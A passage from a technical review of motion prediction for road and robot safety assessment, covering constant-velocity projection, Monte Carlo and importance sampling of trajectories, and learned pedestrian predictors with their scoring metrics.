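where $\Delta t$ is the time between frames. With a position error of 3 cm and 50 frames a second, the rate in Goldhammer and colleagues' recordings, this is 2.1 m/s, which is faster than most people walk. Errors in neighbouring frames are usually similar, which reduces the figure, but the raw estimate is still too noisy to use.

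Prediction then multiplies the velocity error by the prediction time. An error of 0.2 m/s becomes 0.5 m after 2.5 s and almost 1 m after 4.8 s. Whether 0.5 m matters depends on how close the case is to the boundary between a collision and a miss. In the crossing example, the collision course disappears at a walking speed of about 1.75 m/s, so measuring 1.4 m/s as 1.6 m/s doesn't change whether a collision course is predicted. Measuring 1.6 m/s as 1.8 m/s hides a conflict, and measuring 1.8 m/s as 1.6 m/s creates a false one. For the car, direction matters more, since an error of 3° moves its predicted position sideways by about 1 m over 20 m of road.

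Smoothing reduces noise by averaging over time. A simple version, which Goldhammer and colleagues used, is

$$S_k = \alpha y_k + (1-\alpha) S_{k-1}$$

where $y_k$ is the newest velocity measurement, $S_k$ is the smoothed value and $\alpha$ is the weight on the new measurement. With $\alpha = 0.3$, independent random errors shrink to 42% of their original size. But suppose a standing pedestrian suddenly walks at 1.4 m/s. At ten frames a second, the smoothed speed takes six frames to come within 0.2 m/s of the truth, and in that 0.6 s a car at 8 m/s covers 4.8 m.

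Most trackers use a Kalman filter, which predicts the next position and then corrects the prediction by part of its difference from the new measurement. If the filter assumes constant velocity, it treats the first sign of a sudden step partly as noise. Goldhammer and colleagues measured the resulting trade-off between delay and false alarms in 40 scenes of people starting to walk. A method using Kalman filters recognised the start 160 ms after the heel left the ground, with 90% of its alarms correct, and a neural network took 130 ms. When the researchers tuned the detectors to give no false alarms, some starts took 0.4 s or longer to detect.

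Smoothing a recording with later frames as well as earlier ones can remove the lag. Salah and colleagues warn that a robot would have to wait for the later frames. An assessor who smooths this way therefore gets indicator values that the robot could not have had at the time.

### The case for constant velocity

The constant-velocity model predicts the position $\tau$ seconds ahead as

$$\hat{\mathbf p}(t+\tau) = \mathbf p(t) + \mathbf v(t)\,\tau$$

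where $\mathbf p(t)$ and $\mathbf v(t)$ are the latest estimates of position and velocity. In this model, nobody responds to another person, a kerb or a traffic light.

The constant-velocity model needs no training, so it can't have been fitted to how people move in one particular city. Anyone can check a disputed prediction with a pocket calculator. The model also matches the wording of the Oslo definition of a conflict, which refers to a risk of collision if the road users' movements remain unchanged.

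Constant-velocity projection is also often accurate over one or two seconds. In Goldhammer and colleagues' recordings of people walking, a constant-velocity Kalman filter had an average error of 27.6 cm per second of look-ahead, or roughly 0.3 m after one second and 0.55 m after two. *Learning from Humans for Proactive Assistance in Human-Robot Collaborative Transport* (2026) describes a person and a robot carrying an object together. A neural network predicted the object's rotation better than a model that continued the current motion, but the two had similar errors for short-term changes in the object's position.

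The best-known evidence for longer predictions comes from *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues, 2019). The study used recordings of 1,950 pedestrians in five scenes, from places such as university campuses and pedestrian zones. Each model was given 3.2 s of movement and predicted the next 4.8 s. The constant-velocity model, which used only the last two positions, had an average error of 0.39 m over the whole prediction and 0.83 m at its end. The best neural network that produced a single path had errors of 0.44 m and 0.91 m.

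Some of this advantage came from the networks' training. When Schöller and colleagues randomly rotated the training paths to stop the networks memorising the usual walking directions, two networks improved to average errors of 0.41 m and 0.42 m. But giving the networks longer histories or the actual future paths of neighbouring pedestrians still didn't help.

Newer comparisons are mixed. *TrajEvo* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2025) reports an average error of 0.52 m for the constant-velocity model on the same five scenes. The model is deterministic, so the difference from 0.39 m must come from how the two teams prepared or scored the data. The best neural network had an error of 0.20 m, but it made 20 guesses per pedestrian and only the closest counted. A constant-velocity model with random variation, scored the same way, had an error of 0.47 m, so neural networks are now clearly ahead on these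 scenes. On an unfamiliar dataset, however, the best network's error was only about 11% lower than the randomised model's, compared with more than 50% lower on the five scenes.

Uhlemann, Fent and Lienkamp (2023) conclude in *Evaluating Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Methods with Respect to Autonomous Driving* that, for predicting a single path, constant velocity is a good approximation in most cases but misses some common behaviour.

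Tests of constant-velocity prediction around robots have given conflicting results. In *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) had 80 people, half in Michigan and half in Toulouse, build block towers while a robot moved among them. Over 4.8 s, constant velocity had the lowest average error at both sites, 1.15 m in Michigan and 0.93 m in Toulouse, compared with 1.20 m and 1.09 m for a neural network not adapted to the room. This success is modest, because the workspace was only 3.5 m square and predicting that everyone would stand still gave errors of 1.44 m and 1.25 m.

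Aslam, Derajic and colleagues found that a learned predictor was more accurate than constant velocity in tests with a delivery robot (*Model Predictive Control for Crowd Navigation via Learning-Based Trajectory Prediction*, 2025). With one pedestrian, the average error was 0.455 m for the learned predictor and 1.655 m for constant velocity; with three pedestrians, the errors were 0.560 m and 0.938 m. However, the one-pedestrian figures come from only three runs per model. *SICNav-Diffusion* (2025) also reports lower errors for learned predictors than for constant velocity in crowd tests.

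Constant-velocity prediction therefore remains competitive in unfamiliar places and over short periods, but trained models are now more accurate where suitable training data exists.

### When people change what they are doing

Average errors understate the error at the moments that matter most for safety. Most people in these recordings walk steadily most of the time, but a conflict often begins when somebody changes speed or direction. In Goldhammer and colleagues' data, the constant-velocity error was 7.8 cm per second of look-ahead in scenes where people were waiting, 33.5 cm where they were stopping and 44.2 cm where they were starting to walk.

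The direction of the error matters as well as its size. An error can produce a missed conflict, where the model predicts that a dangerous encounter will end without contact, or a false conflict, where it predicts contact although the people involved were never going to collide.

| What happens | What constant velocity predicts | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian waits at the kerb, then steps out | They stay there | Missed until the first step |
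| A pedestrian on the pavement turns to cross | They continue along the pavement | Missed until the turn |
| A pedestrian walks up to the kerb and stops | They walk into the road | False |
| A pedestrian dawdles, then runs across | They arrive after the car has passed | Missed until they run |
| A driver slows down to yield | The car keeps its speed | False |

Suppose the pedestrian in the crossing example waits at the kerb until the car is 12 m away and then walks out at 1.4 m/s. TTC is undefined until the pedestrian steps out, when it becomes 1.46 s. The car can stop in time by braking at 2.7 m/s², but if the tracker takes 0.4 s to register the step, the car must brake at 3.8 m/s². *Analysis and Prediction of Pedestrian Crosswalk Behavior during Automated Vehicle Interactions* (2020) addresses this problem by modelling waiting and crossing as separate states. Its model outperformed constant-velocity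 prediction, and the margin grew as the predictions extended further ahead.

When a pedestrian starts running, a constant-velocity projection can miss a real conflict or record a false one. A pedestrian approaching at 0.5 m/s is projected to pass behind the car, but if they start running at 3 m/s after 1.5 s, the car hits them less than a second later. A pedestrian on a collision course may start running and get clear of the car, which leaves a false conflict in the record.

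Yielding is harder to classify. If a driver always meant to stop, constant velocity gives a poor forecast, but it is still a reasonable way to estimate what would have happened if the driver had not noticed the pedestrian. An assessor should decide whether the indicator is meant to forecast what will happen or describe this hypothetical case. Johnsson and Laureshyn argue that TTC values calculated after evasive action begins can't be trusted, because realistic models of emergency behaviour hardly exist. They prefer the value at the moment the action starts, known as time to accident.

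### Adding acceleration or turning

An obvious improvement is to assume that acceleration stays constant:

$$\hat{\mathbf p}(t+\tau) = \mathbf p(t) + \mathbf v(t)\,\tau + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf a(t)\,\tau^2$$

For pedestrians, this usually makes predictions less accurate. Schöller and colleagues found an average error of 0.84 m, more than twice that of constant velocity, and a final error of 2.11 m. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, the average error was 1.44 m.

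One reason is noise, since estimating acceleration from three positions gives an error of $\sqrt{6}\,\sigma/\Delta t^2$. With a position error $\sigma$ of 5 cm and an interval $\Delta t$ of 0.4 s between positions, that is 0.77 m/s², which puts the prediction off by 2.4 m after 2.5 s. The velocity error from the same data contributes only 0.44 m. The other reason is that people soon stop accelerating. If someone gains 1.4 m/s in their first second of walking, the model predicts a speed of 6.7 m/s by 4.8 s. It also predicts that a braking car will reverse after it stops, unless the programmer holds the speed at zero.

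A constant-turn model keeps the speed and the rate of turning fixed, so the path is a circle. *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026) uses constant velocity for pedestrians on straight paths and writes the circular case as

$$\hat x = c_x + r\cos(\theta + \omega\tau), \qquad \hat y = c_y + r\sin(\theta + \omega\tau)$$

where $(c_x, c_y)$ is the centre of the circle, $r$ its radius, $\theta$ the current angle and $\omega$ the turning rate. This helps with a vehicle in the middle of a turn. For a car driving at 5 m/s around a bend of 10 m radius, constant velocity is wrong by 0.3 m after half a second and by 4.9 m after two seconds. But the constant-turn model fails when the driver straightens up, and pedestrians change direction too often for it to work well. Zhao and colleagues found an average error of 0.84 m for it, compared with 0.52 m for constant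 velocity.

Anis and colleagues combine constant acceleration with a constant steering angle for vehicles, which suits short predictions in bends. *A Generative Model for Closed-Loop Microsimulation of Signalized Intersections* (2026) uses a baseline that keeps a vehicle's speed constant and takes its direction from the lane. The baseline's errors depended on how much past movement was used to estimate speed, and a learned model did better at every horizon up to ten seconds.

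### Deciding whether constant velocity is good enough

The time limits below are rules of thumb from the errors above, and an assessor should check them against recordings from the intended site.

- Up to one second ahead, constant velocity is usually adequate for steady movement, provided that the velocity estimate has caught up with the latest step.
- Between one and two seconds ahead, use it for people walking steadily and vehicles driving straight. If someone is standing near the vehicle's path, add a second calculation in which they set off at walking pace.
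- Beyond two seconds, keep it as a baseline and report another motion model beside it.
- At bends and roundabouts, use a constant-turn or lane-following model for vehicles. In cramped rooms and at signalised crossings, expect frequent errors, because people keep stopping and starting.
- For a before-and-after study, keep the sensor, the smoothing and the model the same. Check also whether the new layout makes more people walk up to the kerb and stop, since that alone would add false conflicts.
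- To score a machine, recalculate the results with each pedestrian's speed 0.2 m/s higher and lower. If the ranking changes, the measurements are not good enough to support it.
- To trigger braking, constant velocity can supply a reason to act, but an undefined TTC is no reason to assume that a person waiting at the kerb will stay there.

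## Sampling many possible trajectories

A constant-velocity model predicts one path per person, so it can only classify a pedestrian at the kerb as on a collision course or not. An assessor who doesn't know whether the pedestrian will walk, wait or run can instead draw many paths at random from a probability distribution over movements and calculate the share that end in a collision. Calculating a result from repeated random draws is called the Monte Carlo method.

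Trajectory sampling came from driver assistance. Broadhurst, Baker and Kanade (2005), in *Monte Carlo Road Safety Reasoning*, generated a probability distribution for the future motion of every car in a scene, to control a car or warn its driver. According to the entry *Collision Probability via Monte Carlo (P-MC)* in the online catalogue Criticality Metrics, their version also counts a car as having collided if it enters ground that isn't drivable. Eidehall and Petersson (2008), in *Statistical Threat Assessment for General Road Scenes Using Monte Carlo Sampling*, treated the future actions of surrounding drivers as random variables and used a model of driver behaviour to judge how likely each manoeuvre was. Mohamed and Saunier then applied sampling to recorded encounters.

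### From random actions to a collision probability

The method describes each road user by a position, a speed $v$ and a direction $\theta$. At every time step of length $\Delta t$, the road user has an acceleration $a$ and a turning rate $\omega$, which determine the next position:

$$v_{k+1} = v_k + a_k\,\Delta t, \qquad \theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \omega_k\,\Delta t$$

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + v_{k+1}\cos\theta_{k+1}\,\Delta t, \qquad y_{k+1} = y_k + v_{k+1}\sin\theta_{k+1}\,\Delta t$$

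The program keeps the speed between zero and a set maximum. If $a$ and $\omega$ are always zero, the velocity is constant. The program then does the following for each frame of a recording.

1. Take the current position, speed and direction of both parties from their tracks.
2. Draw accelerations and turning rates at random and roll each party forward to a fixed time limit. Repeat this until each party has, for example, 100 paths.
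3. Compare every path of one party with every path of the other. If the two come closer than a set distance at the same moment, the pair collides, and the first such moment is its TTC. If the paths cross but the parties arrive at different times, the pair has a predicted PET instead.
4. Combine the pairs into two numbers:

$$P_{\text{coll}} = \frac{\sum_{\text{colliding}} w_{ij}}{\sum_{\text{all}} w_{ij}}, \qquad \text{expected TTC} = \frac{\sum_{\text{colliding}} w_{ij}\,\text{TTC}_{ij}}{\sum_{\text{colliding}} w_{ij}}$$

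Here $w_{ij}$ is the probability weight of the pair of paths $i$ and $j$. When the program draws all paths at random, the weights are equal and $P_{\text{coll}}$ is the share of pairs that collide.

Expected TTC is an average over the colliding pairs only. If just one pair in 10,000 collides, and does so after one second, the expected TTC is one second, which looks alarming even though the encounter will almost certainly end without a collision. An assessor should therefore always report expected TTC together with $P_{\text{coll}}$.

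### What to draw

The variants differ mainly in the second step. Mohamed and Saunier's mildest variant, normal adaptation, imitates the small corrections that everyone makes. At every time step, it draws a new acceleration between −2 and 2 m/s² and a new turning rate between −0.2 and 0.2 rad/s from triangular distributions that peak at zero.

These corrections largely cancel out. At ten steps a second, they spread a car's position along the road by only about 0.6 m (one standard deviation) after 2.5 s, whereas keeping the first draw throughout would give 2.6 m. The spread also depends on the frame rate, shrinking to about 0.3 m at 30 steps a second, so anyone comparing sites filmed at different rates should fix the time between draws.

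A second variant projects several points on each road user instead of one. The video software tracks the points, and the program moves each one forward at constant velocity. The points represent the size of the road user and the uncertainty about its exact position, but the variant does not account for changes in speed or direction.

The third variant, motion pattern matching, uses paths typical of the site. The analyst extracts the main routes from recordings of the site, matches each road user to the routes that fit their movement so far, and adjusts those routes to their current speed. This keeps predicted cars from driving straight into a kerb. St-Aubin and Saunier, in *Road User Collision Prediction Using Motion Patterns Applied to Surrogate Safety Analysis*, used the same idea in the weaving zone of a roundabout, where assuming constant velocity is plainly wrong. Motion pattern matching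 handles unusual behaviour poorly. If everyone in the recordings used the marked crossing, there is no typical path for someone who steps out between parked cars.

Sampling evasive actions estimates how likely the parties are to avoid each other if they try. For each path, the program draws one acceleration between −9.1 and 4.3 m/s² and one steering angle between −0.5 and 0.5 rad, and holds both constant to the end of the path. The ranges are those Broadhurst and colleagues reported for a Lexus saloon. The share of pairs of paths that still collide is the probability of unsuccessful evasive action, a measure Mohamed and Saunier introduced in *Motion prediction methods for surrogate safety analysis* (2013).

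The term "evasive" is slightly too strong, because with a triangular distribution peaking at zero, about 32% of the paths speed up and only 21% brake harder than 4 m/s². The result measures how much room is left to manoeuvre, and a competent driver would usually fail less often than one who chose manoeuvres at random.

### The test on 295 recorded events

Mohamed and Saunier tested the variants on video of 82 collisions and 213 conflicts between vehicles. Constant velocity produced the fewest TTC values, because it often predicted contact only late in the encounter or not at all. Normal adaptation produced more, and the variants using several starting points and typical paths produced the most. They consider this an advantage of the last two, because a longer series of values describes an encounter better and is less affected by noise.

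More values are useful only if they separate collisions from conflicts. The table shows the distribution of events by their worst value, which is the lowest TTC or the highest probability of failed evasion.

| Worst value in the event | Collisions (82) | Conflicts (213) |
|---|---|---|
| TTC below 0.5 s, several starting points | 82% | 37% |
| TTC below 0.5 s, typical paths | 62% | 12% |
| TTC below 1 s, several starting points | 96% | 50% |
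| TTC below 1 s, typical paths | 85% | 46% |
| No TTC at all, several starting points | 2% | 3% |
| No TTC at all, typical paths | 7% | 14% |
| Failed evasion at least 0.8 | 41% | 3% |
| Failed evasion below 0.2 | 17% | 60% |

At 0.5 s, the variant using typical paths misses 20 percentage points more of the collisions than the one using several starting points, but it flags only a third as many conflicts. At 1 s, both variants flag about half the conflicts, and the one using several starting points does better because it catches more collisions. The choice between them therefore depends on the threshold and on whether a missed collision or a false alarm is worse.

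The way the program detects contact probably explains some of the 37%. It counts a collision whenever two predicted positions come within 1.8 m, about the width of a car. That threshold is reasonable between the centres of two cars, but with several starting points, some lie near the edges of the bodies, so two cars that pass with 1.5 m between their sides can count as colliding. Representing the cars as rectangles of the correct size would avoid this.

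Failed evasion is the most selective of the measures, with 41% of collisions and only 3% of conflicts at 0.8 or above, but it also misses the most collisions at that level. In 17% of collisions the probability never reached 0.2, which means that most random actions would have prevented the crash but the drivers took none of them. The measure does not detect inattention, because it stays low whenever a driver has many ways to avoid a crash, even if the driver is looking elsewhere.

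The failed-evasion probability works better in combination with TTC. With several starting points, 67 collisions and 78 conflicts had a minimum TTC below 0.5 s. Also requiring a failed-evasion probability of at least 0.2 cuts the flagged conflicts by nearly half, to 40, but excludes ten of the collisions, leaving 57.

All of these figures come from the worst moment of each event, which for a collision can be the impact itself. TTC should be zero at impact, but it wasn't always, partly because the software has trouble tracking vehicles as they collide. The test therefore measures how well each variant recognises a crash on video, not how much warning it would have given.

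The result also can't be applied to pedestrians without further testing. A pedestrian can stop or turn around within a step or two, so the ranges for acceleration and turning would have to come from recordings of people walking. The 1.8 m rule would also have to be dropped, because it would count some safe passes as hits.

### The crossing example with an uncertain walker

In the crossing example, suppose the car keeps to 8 m/s but the pedestrian's speed is uncertain and normally distributed, with a mean of 1.4 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s. Each sample is one walking speed, which the pedestrian keeps throughout. The car and pedestrian collide if that speed is between 0.55 and 1.75 m/s. A slower pedestrian reaches the car's path after the car has passed, and a faster one is across before it arrives. About 87% of the distribution lies in this range, so about 87% of samples end in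 a collision.

Sampling also smooths out the jump in TTC between pedestrians measured at 1.74 and 1.75 m/s. With a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s around the measured speed, their collision probabilities are 51% and 49%.

But pedestrians who see a car coming often wait for it. If half of them stop at the kerb first, only the other half can collide and the probability falls to about 44%. The assumed chance of stopping matters more than anything else in the calculation:

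| Share who stop first | Collision probability | Expected TTC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 2.46 s |
| 10% | 79% | 2.46 s |
| 50% | 44% | 2.46 s |
| 90% | 9% | 2.46 s |

Expected TTC doesn't move at all, because the pedestrians who stop drop out of the average.

The best source for the share of people who stop is a recording of people at the same kind of crossing facing a car at a similar distance and speed. If an assessor watched 50 such people and half of them stopped, the standard error of that share would be 0.07, which alone makes the collision probability uncertain by about 0.06. More computing can't reduce that uncertainty. An assessor without such a recording should publish the whole table, because choosing a single row would mean guessing the share.

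### How many samples are enough

With $m$ independent samples and a true collision probability $p$, the standard error of the estimate is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}$$

For $p = 0.44$ and $m = 100$, the standard error is 0.05, so 100 samples are enough for a rough answer. Using 10,000 samples reduces the error to 0.005. Pairing 100 paths of one party with 100 of the other also gives 10,000 pairs, but they reuse the same 200 paths, so the error stays closer to that of 100 samples.

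Small probabilities are much harder to estimate. Janson, Schmerling and Pavone (2015) point out in *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* that the error relative to $p$ is about $1/\sqrt{mp}$, so the number of samples, $m$, has to be far larger than $1/p$. Estimating a probability of 1 in 10,000 with a standard error of 10% of that value takes about one million samples. A hundred samples would nearly always contain no collision, and by the same reasoning as for crash-free miles, that result would rule out only probabilities above about 3%.

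When a program samples whole paths, each path counts once towards the collision probability, however long the two bodies overlap. Calculating the probability of overlap at each time step and then combining the steps saves work but gives badly wrong answers. In the version of the crossing example where half the pedestrians stop, the car is level with the pedestrian's line of travel at six steps, from 2.5 to 3.0 s, and the overlap probability falls from 0.42 to 0.27 over those steps. Adding the six values gives 2.1, which isn't a probability. Treating them as independent gives 93%, more than twice the correct 44%, because a pedestrian who is in front of the car at one step is usually still there a tenth of a second later. Janson and colleagues found that such shortcuts can be wrong by large multiples, and that finer time steps make them worse.

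### Importance sampling for rare collisions

Importance sampling reduces the number of samples by drawing dangerous movements more often than they really occur and then giving each one less weight. If $P$ is the real distribution, $Q$ the one used for drawing, and $f(X)$ is 1 when sample $X$ collides and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} f(X_i)\,\frac{P(X_i)}{Q(X_i)}, \qquad X_i \sim Q$$

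The ratio $P/Q$ corrects for sampling from $Q$ instead of $P$, so the estimate is right on average as long as $Q$ can produce every collision that $P$ can.

Suppose a jogger crosses instead of a walker, with a mean speed of 2.86 m/s and the same standard deviation of 0.3 m/s. The jogger normally clears the car's path almost a second before the car arrives, and a collision happens only at speeds below 1.75 m/s, which have a probability of about 1 in 10,000. Plain sampling would need a million draws to estimate this probability with a 10% error. If the assessor instead draws speeds from a normal distribution centred on 1.75 m/s, about half of them lead to a collision. To correct for this, a draw of 1.75 m/s counts as about 0.001 of a collision and a draw of 1.6 m/s as 0.00017. This method needs only about 420 draws for the same error.

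The gains are similar in more complicated problems. *Evaluating Trajectory Collision Probability through Adaptive Importance Sampling for Safe Motion Planning* (Schmerling and Pavone, 2016) used fewer than 500 samples to estimate a 0.4% chance that a simulated aeroplane would hit an obstacle. With that many samples, plain sampling would have had a relative error of about 70%. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) applies the method to a car that has to brake behind another. The estimate converged quickly on a failure probability of 0.00845, which was checked with 100 million plain samples.

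If $Q$ rarely produces some type of collision that $P$ makes fairly likely, the estimate will usually be too low and will occasionally jump when one heavily weighted sample appears. To address this, Schmerling and Pavone include the original distribution $P$ among those they sample from, so that it can produce collisions nobody thought of.

The method also cannot correct a wrong $P$. The jogger's calculated collision probability relies on a normal distribution nearly four standard deviations from its mean, where nobody has data. If 1 in 1,000 joggers trips and falls in front of the car, the true probability is about ten times the calculated one. Very small collision probabilities generally have this serious weakness, and an assessor should treat them as conclusions about the model until crash data support them.

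Assessors also use importance sampling on whole drives. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, propose simulating traffic in which other road users behave dangerously more often than in reality, then weighting the results to recover an unbiased crash rate. The assessor needs no access to the automated vehicle's internal workings, but the rate is unbiased only with respect to the simulated traffic.

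### Two parties who react to each other

The algorithm samples the car's path and the pedestrian's path independently, which assumes that neither reacts to the other. Suppose the driver stops in half of encounters and the pedestrian stops in half. If they decide independently, neither stops in a quarter of encounters, and the collision probability is 22%. If they make eye contact and exactly one always gives way, the probability is zero. If both always make the same choice, neither stops in half of encounters, and the probability is 44%. Separate data on drivers and pedestrians cannot show which case applies, because the two individual distributions are the same in all three.

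The survey *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) distinguishes marginal prediction, which multiplies separate distributions for each party, from joint prediction, which describes the parties' movements together. According to *A Joint Prediction Method of Multi-Agent to Reduce Collision Rate* (2024), marginal prediction can produce paths that overlap or collide because it ignores how the parties affect each other. In *MAP-Former*, Steiner, Klemp and Stiller (2024) conclude that methods with little or no information about these dependencies can't assess risk reliably. Their own method predicts how the movements of each pair of road users vary together. Joint predictions usually come from neural networks trained on recordings.

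Drawing each party's trajectory independently therefore gives a poor forecast, but it suits the hypothetical case in which neither party notices the other. Reporting the resulting collision rate as the probability of a crash would be a mistake.

### Uses with pedestrians and robots since 2025

Some studies of pedestrians still use a single path instead of sampling many. *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (2026) uses one curved path per party to identify 411 critical encounters between pedestrians and automated vehicles, and 2,404 with human drivers. Other studies include uncertainty but calculate its effect directly, without sampling. *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation for Pedestrian Navigation* (2025) predicts straight paths whose uncertainty grows with time and integrates the overlap between them. In *Risk Estimation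 for Automated Driving*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) object to the amount of computation Monte Carlo sampling requires. They instead cover each body with overlapping circles, a method that never underestimates the collision probability for the assumed distribution. Their estimate also includes the severity of each type of impact.

*AI2-Active Safety* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) computes a TTC for each of several predicted paths on motorways and keeps the full probability-weighted distribution. This is more informative than an expected TTC, which would average a 10% chance of contact in one second and a 90% chance of contact in five seconds to 4.6 s, a value that looks harmless.

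Sampling is most developed in robots that use it to choose their own path. The planner in *Dynamic Risk-Aware MPPI for Mobile Robots in Crowds* (Trevisan, Mustafa and colleagues, 2025) compares 400 candidate paths over the next four seconds. For each time step, it draws 20,000 points from the area around those paths and looks up how likely a pedestrian is to be at each point. It reuses the same points for all 400 candidates, which makes the calculation fast enough to run five times a second.

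In a simulated corridor with 12 pedestrians, the robot got through without a collision in 98% of runs, compared with 43% for a similar planner that used only the average predicted paths. Another planner that accounted for uncertainty managed 96%, so most of the benefit came from considering uncertainty at all. Trevisan and colleagues also ran a real robot among five people for 65 seconds without a collision. This test shows the program is fast enough but is almost no evidence of its safety.

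The planner tries to keep the collision probability below 5% at each time step, but the probability over the whole journey can be higher. It also predicts that pedestrians will move at constant velocity with random variation, whereas the simulated pedestrians steered around the robot. As a result, the robot could choose a path that met the limit and still exceed the limit a moment later.

Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026), in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, tested the accuracy of such probabilities in simulation. They compared a robot's predicted risk for the next step with whether it then came within 0.8 m of a pedestrian, which they counted as contact. When the robot underestimated the uncertainty in both its own position and the pedestrians' movements, the average predicted risk in the densest crowd was 0.09%, but contact occurred in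 4.8% of steps. Even with the settings that gave the most accurate probabilities, the predicted risk was 1.6% and the actual rate was 4.1%.

Exaggerating the uncertainty can also be unsafe. When Serfling and colleagues inflated the uncertainty about both the robot's and the pedestrians' positions, the predicted risk fell from 1.59% to 0.76%, the robot sped up, and it reached its goal in 67% of runs instead of 95%. They call this probability dilution, because the possible positions are spread so widely that little probability is left at any one place. Dilution may not fully explain the result, because the success rate was even lower, 47%, when they inflated only the uncertainty about the robot's own position.

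The crossing example shows the same effect. For the pedestrian expected to walk at 1.4 m/s, raising the standard deviation from 0.3 to 0.5 m/s lowers the collision probability from 87% to 71%. For the one expected to walk at 1.9 m/s and just miss the car, the same change raises the probability from 30% to 38%. A wider distribution lowers the estimated risk when a collision is predicted and raises it when a miss is predicted, so an assessor can't assume that a large spread is cautious and has to match the spread to the actual prediction errors.

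## Using learned models of how people move

In the crossing example, the collision probability depended mostly on a guess about how many pedestrians stop at the kerb. A learned predictor replaces such guesses with a neural network trained on recordings of people moving. The network takes a person's recent track and a map of the surroundings and produces several possible future paths, each with a weight meant to be its probability.

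### From a track and a map to several paths

*DD-MDN* (Hetzel, Turacan and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent predictor of this type. Its inputs are a pedestrian's last eight positions, covering 3.2 s, and a grid showing where people can walk within 10 m.

1. A recurrent network processes the positions in order and updates a set of numbers that summarises the track. A second network summarises the grid.
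2. A diffusion model starts from random noise and, guided by both summaries, refines it in a few steps into normal distributions for the pedestrian's position at each of the next 12 time steps.
3. The program links these distributions over time into a few main paths and gives each a weight. The weights add up to one.
4. It adds variations around the main paths, more of them around the heavier ones, until there are 20 in total. At this stage it also takes account of neighbours, using a transformer that learns which of them matter.

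Training adjusts the network's parameters to give a higher probability to the path each pedestrian actually took. The network learns only the patterns in the recordings and has no built-in rules about kerbs or right of way.

Social-LSTM, an influential network from 2016, runs a recurrent network for each pedestrian. At every step, it combines the summaries of nearby pedestrians on a small grid, called social pooling, so that each person's forecast depends on the others. Transformers learn how much weight to give each neighbour or past moment, without using a grid. Many diffusion models generate the path directly from noise. New noise gives a new path, so these models are well suited to sampling different possible paths.

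The older alternative is the social force model, which Helbing and Molnár published in 1995. It treats people as particles that their goals pull and their neighbours push:

$$\frac{d\mathbf v_i}{dt} = \frac{\mathbf v_i^0 - \mathbf v_i}{\tau} + \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{A}{B}\, e^{-d_{ij}/B}\, \mathbf n_{ij}$$

Here $\mathbf v_i$ is person $i$'s velocity, $\mathbf v_i^0$ is their preferred velocity and $\tau$ is their reaction time. The distance to neighbour $j$ is $d_{ij}$, and $\mathbf n_{ij}$ is the direction away from that neighbour. $A$ and $B$ set the strength and range of the push, and walls add similar terms. A person standing still who wants to walk at 1.4 m/s and has a reaction time of 0.5 s initially accelerates at 2.8 m/s².

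The social force model has only a few parameters, and each has a meaning that an assessor can check. But a push that depends on distance alone works badly for cars. If $B$ is 1 m, the push from a car 20 m away is about two billionths of its maximum, even though the car in the crossing example arrives in 2.5 s.

Prédhumeau, Mancheva and colleagues (2022), in *Agent-Based Modeling for Predicting Pedestrian Trajectories Around an Autonomous Vehicle*, add a decision model to a social force model for encounters that are heading for a conflict. They based the decision model on videos of people crossing in front of a vehicle, who ran, slowed down, stopped, or hesitated and stepped back, usually without leaving their path. The combined model predicted pedestrians' movements around a vehicle better than social forces alone. Prédhumeau and colleagues preferred hand-written rules to a neural network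 partly because recordings of pedestrians meeting vehicles in shared spaces are rare, which leaves little training data.

### How a good score can hide a missed collision

Researchers usually score predictors by distance. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the predicted and actual positions, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step:

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|\hat{\mathbf p}_t - \mathbf p_t\|, \qquad \text{FDE} = \|\hat{\mathbf p}_T - \mathbf p_T\|$$

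For a predictor that produces $k$ paths, best-of-$k$ average displacement error (ADE) and final displacement error (FDE) use only the smallest error among the paths. On the five outdoor scenes that most studies use, Hetzel and colleagues' network has a best-of-20 ADE of 0.19 m and an FDE of 0.31 m. They note that progress on these scenes has been flat since 2023.

Suppose 100 pedestrians stand at the kerb in the crossing example, with the car 20 m away and keeping its speed. Ninety wait, and the other ten walk out at 1.4 m/s. The car would hit each of those ten after 2.46 s. One predictor predicts that everyone waits. It is exact for the ninety, but its error for the ten grows to 3.5 m by 2.5 s. Another correctly predicts who will walk but places everybody 0.4 m from their true position. The table shows the scores for both predictors at half-second steps.

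| Predictor | ADE | FDE | Collisions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone waits | 0.21 m | 0.35 m | 0 of 10 |
| Recognises the walkers, always 0.4 m off | 0.40 m | 0.40 m | 10 of 10 |

Both scores favour the predictor that misses every collision.

Best-of-$k$ scores miss a different kind of error because they ignore the probabilities a predictor assigns to its paths. If a predictor offers one path in which the person waits and one in which they walk out, its best-of-2 error is zero for all 100 people. It could give walking out a probability of 0.1% instead of the correct 10%, and an assessor using it would underestimate the collision probability a hundredfold.

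Some benchmarks use scores meant to correct this. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes one called brier-minFDE, which adds $(1-p)^2$ to the final error of the closest path, where $p$ is the probability the predictor gave that path. In the kerb example, the average penalty is 0.090 for the correct probabilities and 0.100 for the hundredfold error, so the score barely separates them. The negative log-likelihood, which averages $-\ln p$ for what actually happened, separates them more clearly, at 0.33 and 0.69, so an assessor comparing predictors should ask for it.

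### Prediction studies that measure safety

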